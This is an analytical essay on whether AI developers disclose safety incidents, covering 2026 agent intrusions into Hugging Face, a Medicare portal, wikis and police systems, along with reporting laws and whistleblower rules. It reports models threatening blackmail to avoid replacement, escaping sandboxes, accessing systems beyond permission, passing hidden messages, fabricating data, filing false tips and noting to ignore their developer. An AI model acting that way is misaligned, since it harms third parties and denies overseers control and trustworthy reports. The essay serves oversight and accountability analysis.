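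Publishing more can also damage a developer's reputation. Anthropic's 120-page card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a fictional scenario in which the model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, and another test in which it reported its users to the authorities. Goldman writes that this provoked much anger at Anthropic on social media, with some people saying the results made them distrust the model and the company. She feared that other developers would respond by disclosing less. This is the disclosure penalty, D, and it fell on the company that had reported the most. OpenAI was also criticized for publishing no card for GPT-4.1, but that story was much less interesting because there was no striking test result to report.

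### What companies choose to publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a broader picture than individual cards. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about matters such as its training data, computing power, risk tests and users. They invite companies to submit the information, and collect it themselves when a company doesn't. In the December 2025 edition, the average score of 13 companies was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM came first with 95. The large AI developers did much worse:

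| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |

The researchers changed many of the questions between the two editions and made some harder, so part of the fall in scores comes from changes to the test. Companies also gain points for publishing information, whether or not it is true. But harder questions don't explain why Meta lost 29 points and Anthropic only five. If customers had been punishing secrecy, the low scorers should have had trouble selling their products, but one of them, OpenAI, had the most popular chatbot in the world.

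Companies also decide which research to publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities had produced between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to pick out the 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and shaping their behaviour before release. Only 4% of these company papers, roughly 15 in five years, dealt with risks that arise once a product is in use in areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion or misinformation.

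Strauss and colleagues suggest a commercial motive, since a company that studies how its product harms people produces evidence for regulators and for anyone suing it. Their comparison weakens this explanation, because the figure for universities was only 6%. Academics have no product to protect, so something else must be holding them back. One likely obstacle is that the companies hold the records of how people use their products. Counting papers also can't show whether a company studied a harm and published nothing, which would be concealment, or never studied it at all.

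### Where backlash worked quickly

| What the public did not know | For how long | Who exposed it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | About five years | Former staff, Vox | Dropped the clause in six days |
| Intrusion at OpenAI | About 15 months after staff heard | Two insiders, New York Times | Nothing traceable to the report |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Unknown | A leaked document, Reuters | Deleted passages before publication, added limits in two weeks |
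| Gemini 2.5 Pro test results | Three weeks | Researchers, press | Published a short card |
| Grok 4 test results | Six weeks | Researchers at rival companies | Published a card |
| GPT-4.1 test results | No card ever published | Researchers, press | Opened a general page on testing |

The two fastest corrections, by OpenAI and Meta, fit the idea that backlash works best when the problem is easy to fix and easy to understand. Each company could solve the immediate problem by deleting text, and one sentence was enough to explain what it had done wrong. The response to the open letter of June 2024 also fits, because OpenAI had already agreed to the demand that was easiest to meet and would not grant the hardest one.

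GPT-4.1 does not fit this pattern. OpenAI released it without a safety report, which is an easy complaint to understand, and another system card would have cost the company very little, since it was rich and had already published many. But few people were angry. Goldman quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who said that people who need information about models, including him, are "a minority in the world". OpenAI's employees cared about their shares, and parents cared about their children, but hardly anybody cancels a subscription over a missing safety report. A system card also costs little only if the company has already run the tests. If it hasn't, producing one takes weeks of work, and the company may not like the results.

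Six cases can't settle the question, and these six are unusual because all of them were exposed. The table omits concealment that nobody has discovered, which probably differs from the concealment it includes. Suppose companies are hiding 100 practices. Twenty appear in widely circulated documents, and half of those become public. The other 80 are known only to small teams, and one in 20 becomes public. The public then learns of ten practices of the first kind and four of the second, so widely circulated documents account for 71% of the exposed cases but only 20% of all the practices companies hid. Even wide circulation doesn't guarantee quick exposure, since OpenAI kept a contract secret for five years although every departing employee received it.

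The missing cases could also bias the result about speed. Journalists are drawn to facts that are easy to grasp, and insiders may be more inclined to leak practices that are easy to fix. If so, the exposed cases make public pressure look more effective than it would be against an average hidden practice.

### Models used inside the company

The least visible practices are likely to concern models that a company uses for its own work. Developers now have their most capable models write code, run experiments and help train the next models, sometimes long before release. No customer sees this work and no outside tester can buy access to it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what outsiders would need to know. Their list includes:

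- the tasks the models perform, and how long they run without a person steering them
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews
- what the company forbids the models to do, and who has access to them
- whether anyone has tried to make the models fool the systems that monitor them

Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned or compromised model could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data that trains its successor. The public currently depends on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its Codex coding model to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions, and Anthropic has said that staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. Before releasing Mythos, Anthropic also reported a large rise in the model's hacking ability, so the anger over Claude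 Opus 4 had evidently not deterred the company from publishing bad news.

In these statements, companies disclose that they use their models internally but reveal little about how closely anyone supervises them. California and the European Union both require some reporting on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies which facts a company must disclose or make public.

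Charnock and colleagues think most objections to disclosure can be answered. A company could publish a summary that gives away no trade secrets and share the details with auditors or regulators in confidence. They concede that summaries can't fully remove the risk of criticism for a developer that admits to letting its models work with little supervision, but they reply that finding a dangerous practice early is in the developer's own interest. That is a good reason for a company to look for such practices but a weaker reason to disclose them, because the company can fix a problem privately and avoid the criticism.

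AI companies sometimes let outsiders test their safety measures. Anthropic invited David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to attack some of the systems the company uses to monitor its internal agents. Over three weeks, he found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. A journalist or customer who suspected the same weaknesses could not have checked, and a company with more to hide could have chosen not to invite him.

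## How AI companies disclosed the agent incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other people's computer systems, mostly during tests of the agents. Several victims noticed nothing, so the companies could choose when to tell them and whether to tell anyone else. The table gives the dates of the main cases, with a dash where a date or outcome remains unclear.

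| Incident | Date of event | Company learned of it | Affected party told | Made public | Who spoke first | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20–21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face | Lawsuit, official inquiries, delayed training runs |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI to the agency, the prime minister to the public | Government taskforce, apology from OpenAI |
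| Three organisations breached (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one not yet reached | 30 July | Anthropic | Halt to cyber tests, outside review |
| Three companies breached (Google's Gemini) | May | — | — | September | Wall Street Journal | — |
| Posts on a German wiki (OpenAI) | — | Some weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | — | 4 September | Outside researchers | New reporting rules at OpenAI |
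| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic to the police | Police rebuke, end of the test process |
| Edits and heavy traffic on Wikimedia sites (OpenAI) | Partly in May | — | Wikimedia found it | 5 October | Wikimedia | Review by OpenAI and Wikimedia |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, itself detected an intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose system was responsible.

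OpenAI didn't know either. It contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI's own alarms went off on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some credentials its investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

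Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives the correct total, but for about nine of those days OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. Most of the delay was therefore a failure of monitoring, and OpenAI knew without telling Hugging Face for only the last day or so.

OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages for one another on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board. OpenAI first disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

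Those ten weeks count as concealment if one team's observation counts as the company's knowledge. By that standard, large companies will constantly be "concealing" things that nobody with authority has heard of, but without it, a company can avoid blame by keeping awkward findings within the teams that made them. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing what that team saw in May, because few outsiders could have discovered it.

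### Not noticing and not telling

For four of the incidents, the dates are good enough to show how long the company took to notice the incident and how long it then stayed silent. The last two columns both count from the day the company noticed.

| Incident | Days before the company noticed | Days until it told the affected party | Days until the public knew of its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 0–1 | 1 |
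| Medicare portal | 54 | 30 | 44 |
| Anthropic's three organisations | 85–114 for the earliest | 3 | 6 |
| Philadelphia police | 72 | 9 | 11 |

In all four cases the company took longer to notice the incident than to tell the victim once it had noticed. The Philadelphia case began when an Anthropic model, practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A filter marked the tip as spam and no detective saw it. Anthropic told the police 81 days after the model sent it, and nine days after discovering it. Critics tend to add the two periods together. The police, for example, called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

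Blaming a company for the total gives it a reason to watch its agents more closely as they work. But it also makes old incidents more damaging to report than recent ones, which discourages the company from searching old records.

Anthropic's earlier case shows that a company can find such incidents quickly once it looks. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, and by the next day had identified all three breaches, the earliest from April. Anthropic had the records all along and conceded that it and its testing partner could have reviewed them more thoroughly. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the breaches.

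OpenAI was responsible for only part of the 44 days in the Medicare case. Emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November, at a senator's request, show how it handled OpenAI's notice, which arrived on 10 September. According to Information Age, OpenAI sent the notice to an inbox for tips from the public, where Services Australia staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office found out on 19 September, and the public found out on 24 September.

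Government staff were also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they did. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without "mutual agreement". Victims may also want to keep a breach quiet, because they need time to repair a system or are embarrassed that an outsider found the vulnerability. A company that wants to delay disclosure can therefore sometimes get the cooperation of the organisation it harmed.

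The public knows least about the Gemini case. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian site BZH, mentions that Google's model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest breach was in April. Google confirmed the incident in September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. If Google noticed the breaches in May, it kept them from the public for more than three months, but it may have noticed them only in September, in which case it concealed almost nothing.

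### Whether likely exposure made companies speak sooner

Under the condition p(D + C) > D + B, disclosure becomes more attractive as the chance of exposure, p, rises. OpenAI's conduct roughly fits this. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, called in law enforcement and collected a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, so OpenAI could hardly expect its role to stay hidden. OpenAI disclosed that role within about a day of working out what had happened. But it took 30 days to report the Medicare breach, which nobody in Australia had noticed.

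OpenAI said nothing publicly about AI agents' activity on a German wiki until outside researchers reported it. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that agents had made about 17,000 posts on the wiki, a site for software developers that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

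Two anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and said it had been unable to respond to the claims because Reuters and the researchers would not show it the findings before publication. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* points out that if Reuters' sources were right, OpenAI already knew about the incident and lacked only the text of the report.

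OpenAI had a better defence, saying that it had treated the wiki posts as an example of misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and that they resembled examples it had already shared. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that distinction, because the attack had security consequences for a third party while the posts looked to OpenAI like a research finding. OpenAI may also have thought nobody would look at a dormant wiki.

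Anthropic's cases fit the prediction badly. The organisations it breached hadn't noticed, so the chance of exposure looked low, yet Anthropic told them within three days and the public within six. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police, who were also unaware. Companies therefore took three days, nine days or a month to disclose incidents when exposure seemed unlikely. With only four datable cases, any pattern could easily be chance.

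The other terms in the condition may explain more. Suppose a company before July matched the earlier example, with p = 0.2, D = 10 and B = 0, so C had to exceed 40. After OpenAI's admission, victims and journalists were searching for similar incidents, which would raise p, and another confession would look less shocking, which would lower D. If p rose to 0.4 and D fell to 5, C would only have to exceed 7.5.

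Anthropic also had something to gain from disclosing its breaches after OpenAI, since an admission damages a company less when a rival has done worse. In its post, Anthropic contrasted its breaches with OpenAI's, saying that it had found its own through "a proactive review" and that its newest model had stopped when it identified its target as real. Both statements may be true, but Anthropic began the review because of OpenAI's scandal.

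Some of Anthropic's later disclosures are harder to explain as good public relations. In September it extended its search to 481 million transcripts and raised its count of incidents from three to four, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Anthropic also reran one incident as a simulation with two newer models. It admitted, though no outsider could have forced it to, that these models still took harmful actions "at concerning rates", although much less often than the original model.

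### OpenAI's reporting rules

On 16 September, 12 days after the wiki report, OpenAI announced rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how they work. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks:

- "Ready for disclosure" means that OpenAI will report the case publicly within six business days.
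- A case that needs a minor investigation gets 12 business days.
- A case that needs a larger investigation takes longer. This track will generally cover complex cases involving third parties.

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal or other disclosure obligations can delay the details. An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. That appeal stays inside the company, although the employees who signed the open letter of 2024 had asked for a route outside it.

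Under these limits, OpenAI would have had to disclose the Medicare breach publicly by 19 August on the fastest track, or by 27 August on the middle one, if it had started counting on 11 August. It did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. But the breach involved a third party and took some investigating, so it would probably have gone on the slowest track, for which Fried and Sabin give no time limit. The deadlines are firmest for incidents that stay inside OpenAI, where no victim needs to repair anything.

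The risk of tipping off other intruders justifies a delay in telling the public, but not in telling the victim. A stronger rule would set a short deadline for warning the victim privately and a longer one for reporting publicly.

OpenAI published six incidents with the rules. In general terms, its models had:

- hidden mistakes or invented data
- looked for credentials they had no permission to use
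- put files on public websites
- passed messages between training runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate
- left instructions in their own notes to ignore the developer

The earliest incident happened the previous October, about eleven months before the announcement. Fried and Sabin don't say when OpenAI noticed each incident, so readers can't tell from their account how much of that time was concealment.

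Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared disclosure standard. The Next Web had already pointed out, in response to a similar claim, that OpenAI had signed a European code that sets deadlines for telling officials about serious breaches and harm. But that code doesn't clearly cover a dormant wiki full of agents' posts or most of the six incidents, so OpenAI's rules fill a gap.

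Published deadlines can also put pressure on victims to tell the public, an effect OpenAI probably didn't plan. The Australian officials who worried about being pre-empted had just read news reports of the six- and 12-day limits, and one asked whether the Medicare breach fell under either. The minister had requested an urgent meeting the day before, so the limits didn't start the government's response, but they may have hurried it.

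### Punishment and credit

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, reacted mildly to OpenAI's admission, saying he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic publicly commended OpenAI for publishing its report. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI over the attack, and OpenAI said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". Officials also opened several inquiries.

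OpenAI would probably have faced much of this anyway, because Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI explained it. The case is therefore little help in judging how much a purely voluntary disclosure harms a company. The Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip are better tests, because in both cases the companies told victims who were unaware of what had happened.

In both cases the authorities complained about the delay as well as the misconduct. The Philadelphia police objected to both the detection and the reporting, and the Australian prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long". His government otherwise played the breach down. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called its impact "relatively minor". These reactions are better read as a case for prompt notice, which would have removed the most quotable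 part of the complaint, than as evidence that honesty earns public criticism.

Neither company seems to have received much credit from the people it told. The Philadelphia police said that Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards, and there is no sign that they thanked it for reporting a message that their own filter had hidden. Without Anthropic's notice, they would almost certainly never have known that an AI model wrote the message.

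The six incidents of 16 September appear to have done OpenAI little direct harm. ChatGPT's traffic reached a record that month, with no visible loss of customers. But each admission gives journalists material for later stories. Anderson mentioned OpenAI's six reports as background in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, although a rival's model had sent the tip. The Pulse of NH did the same with Anthropic's three breaches from July. Companies that disclose often will keep appearing in such coverage, unlike those that have disclosed nothing.

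Anthropic's report of 9 October drew attention to incidents besides the fabricated homicide tip. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting, lists several American government agencies among those affected, including the White House. The State Department said that an Anthropic agent had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, which looks right for these cases, but the company still faced headlines about a rogue AI and a murder.

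### The case that disclosure worked

In 2026, one disclosure led to another. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it. OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, and Anthropic began its review two days later. OpenAI also searched its old records and found the Medicare breach. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its logs after hearing about agents on other wikis.

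This chain uncovered incidents that customers, journalists and the victims' own security staff had missed, which is a fair point in favour of voluntary disclosure. The companies did most of the searching and told the victims, including those who had noticed nothing. They also accepted some outside scrutiny. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and on the same day METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Anthropic entered talks with METR about a review with access to all of its transcripts.

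Public pressure seems to have contributed to OpenAI's reporting rules, which came less than two weeks after the press revealed that the company had kept quiet about the wiki. Much also depended on luck. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, OpenAI might still have detected it through its own alarms on 19 July, but Anthropic's review and the long search that found the Medicare breach both followed a public scandal.

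### What companies choose to report

Critics reply that outsiders mostly know what the companies decided to tell them. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. Many of the key events fell in that week, but an agent had left the first message for other agents on 12 May, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in late May, and the agents went on attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July. An independent review of that week can establish what the agents did then, but it is much less useful for finding out who at OpenAI could have stopped them in June.

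The number of incidents is also hard to interpret. OpenAI published six, but an outsider can't tell whether its staff chose them from seven candidates or 700. A company may be tempted to publish only its least damaging failures, much as Milgrom's salesman was tempted to report only his most favourable data. Anthropic's total depends on what it searched for. Its July review looked for models that had reached the internet from tests meant to be sealed off, so it didn't cover the false police tip, which came from a process in which the model was supposed to use websites.

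Victims can sometimes investigate incidents themselves, but this takes skill and money. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reported unauthorised edits, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, and millions of automated requests that the foundation attributed to OpenAI's agents. Almost all the edits were tests in areas that ordinary readers don't see, and the foundation found no sign of compromised systems or data. The requests may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

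The Wikimedia Foundation has its own security teams, but it could say only that it believed the agents were OpenAI's, and it complained about how much effort it took to trace them. OpenAI said it was reviewing the activity with the foundation and had not independently verified the link to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. A small charity or a town library with one part-time technician would have little chance of identifying even the likely developer.

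More cases have kept appearing. Digital Trends' *Wikipedia says rogue OpenAI agents attacked its platforms and hammered its servers* mentions a United Nations website that OpenAI's agents flooded with requests in June, and links to a story about a second Australian government breach that OpenAI had revealed. These cases are evidence that the companies are still looking for incidents and reporting them, but also that their earlier accounts were incomplete.

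The Wikimedia Foundation asked AI companies, at a minimum, to make their agents easy for website owners to identify. That would raise p without relying on companies to disclose incidents, because affected website owners could find the company's name in their own logs. It would work best for ordinary traffic, such as the millions of requests to Wikimedia. An agent that had already bypassed other restrictions might also avoid identifying itself, and the website's owner would again have to wait for the company to notify them.

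## Reporting laws, regulators and protection for whistleblowers

A law could require a developer to warn the owner of a website its agents have broken into, but the main AI laws passed so far only require developers to tell officials. Legislators can also change how a company weighs hiding a problem against disclosing it. In the condition p(D + C) > D + B, inspections and protection for whistleblowers raise p, the chance of exposure, and fines for hiding a problem raise C, the cover-up penalty. A safe harbour lowers D, the company's loss from admitting a problem, by promising lighter treatment for self-reporting. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days usually escapes a penalty from the aviation regulator.

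A safe harbour works best when it excludes companies that others expose. With D = 10, B = 0 and p = 0.2, C had to exceed 40 for disclosure to be the better choice. If the regulator reduces the loss of a company that confesses by 4, C has to exceed only 20. If companies that others expose get the same reduction, C has to exceed 24. Leniency also gives a company less reason to avoid the unsafe practice, so a sensible safe harbour would waive the regulator's fine but leave victims free to claim damages.

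### Three laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gave the state's RAISE Act the same thresholds. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the reporting duty applies to the most capable of them.

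| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| If life is in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate limit in the act |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
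| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protection for staff | Employees who handle the most serious risks | None in the act | The EU's general whistleblower directive |

Europe's specific deadlines, from two to 15 days, come from a code of practice that companies can choose to sign.

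California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline can also start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company can't gain time by putting off a formal decision. If OpenAI found the Medicare breach on 11 August and these laws had covered it, the reports would have been due by 26 August in California and 14 August in New York. But neither deadline starts until the company notices something is wrong, and OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach.

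Both states keep incident reports out of public records. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027 and New York from 2028. Secrecy lowers D for a company that reports an incident to officials, because its customers won't read about it, but it also means the public can't react to the incident. Neither law requires the developer to tell the victim, so a report to California's Office of Emergency Services would have reached Services Australia only if an official had passed it on.

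California's law began as a tougher bill. A draft required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final act does not. Later amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the same committee's analysis. New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring audits from 2028.

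### Which incidents count

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", of which it lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
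- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the act did not oblige OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack, because it covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. Three of the act's four kinds of reportable incident do require such harm, but the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, does not. KQED also cites the act's exception for safety evaluations, but this covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. A lawyer could therefore argue that the attack was reportable under the fourth category if the agents deceived OpenAI as well as getting past its security. The developer is the first to decide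 whether an incident qualifies, so officials may never hear of those it leaves out.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition of an incident, which includes events that could have caused harm. These near misses are useful to safety officials because they are much more common than disasters. They are also the easiest events for a developer to conceal, since nobody has been hurt.

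In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would probably cover the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, but it would not cover the posts on the German wiki or the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because neither involved confidential information.

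### Fines beside revenue

Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion. The figure came from unnamed sources and extrapolates from current sales, so it is not the audited turnover on which the European Union would base a fine. It still gives an idea of scale:

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 7.5 minutes |
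| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $2.1 billion | 11 days |

Suppose that admitting an incident would cost a company $10 million, that the hidden practice earns it nothing extra, and that the fine is the only penalty for covering up the incident. The company then does better by disclosing if the chance of exposure is above 10/11, or 91%, under SB 53, but above only about 0.5% under the maximum European fine.

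The gap between European and Californian fines would be smaller in practice. European officials must keep fines proportionate and are unlikely to impose the maximum for one late report. California can fine a company for each violation, so ten unreported incidents could cost $10 million. A finding that a company broke the law might also frighten business customers more than the fine does. But SB 53's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

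SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The ban covers developers that mislead people about their safeguards before anything has gone wrong, which deadlines for reporting incidents do not. Only California's attorney general can sue to fine violators.

### Staff who report problems

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. These laws did little for the employees who signed the open letter of 2024, because the risks that worried them weren't illegal. SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting employees who reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, whether or not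 the developer has broken a law.

The act also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show only that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports with directors every quarter.

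These special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who finds an alarming log doesn't qualify, though SB 53 leaves intact her right to report a violation under California's general whistleblower law. The final amendments removed protection for contractors, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) covers critics' complaints about such late changes. The act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not leaks to journalists, who exposed OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2023 intrusion.

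A simple calculation shows why the number of protected people matters. Suppose 20 employees know about a hidden practice, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If protection raises that chance to 5%, the results are:

| Who is protected | Chance that someone reports | Cover-up penalty needed (D = 10, B = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18% | 45 |
| Five of the 20 | 33% | 20 |
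| All 20 | 64% | 6 |

Employees' decisions to speak up aren't really independent, because colleagues influence one another, and one dismissal can silence a whole team. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if she is, SB 53's special protections might not have helped her, because harm to children from a chatbot is unlikely to meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

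The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November.

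### What regulators have done

SB 53 had been in force for about six weeks when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but did not say whether it would investigate.

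Officials responded more strongly to the incidents of the summer. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into it. Bonta can draw on more than SB 53, because OpenAI made binding security commitments to him in 2025 in return for approval of its restructuring, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

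The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone furthest. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands (a form of subpoena), each more than 50 pages long. They cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the agency also intends to question senior executives under oath. Such an inquiry can raise p for incidents that are already in a company's records, even if no outsider has heard of them. But the FTC usually sues over unfair or deceptive practices, and that kind of lawsuit fits a company that misled its customers about safety better than one that hid a break-in at somebody else's website.

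Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before the FTC's demands became public. Their suit concerns young people's safety and mental health, so it does not show that concealing agent incidents leads to lawsuits. OpenAI testified to Australia's parliamentary inquiry. The European Commission has requested information and can fine a company that refuses to answer or gives a misleading answer. By November, none of these actions appears to have led to a penalty for concealing an AI incident.

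On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, noted that news of the FTC's investigation came one day later. If a company signs such an accord and then ignores it, and outsiders find out, it could face accusations of hypocrisy, which would add something to C.

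### Whether backlash brought them in

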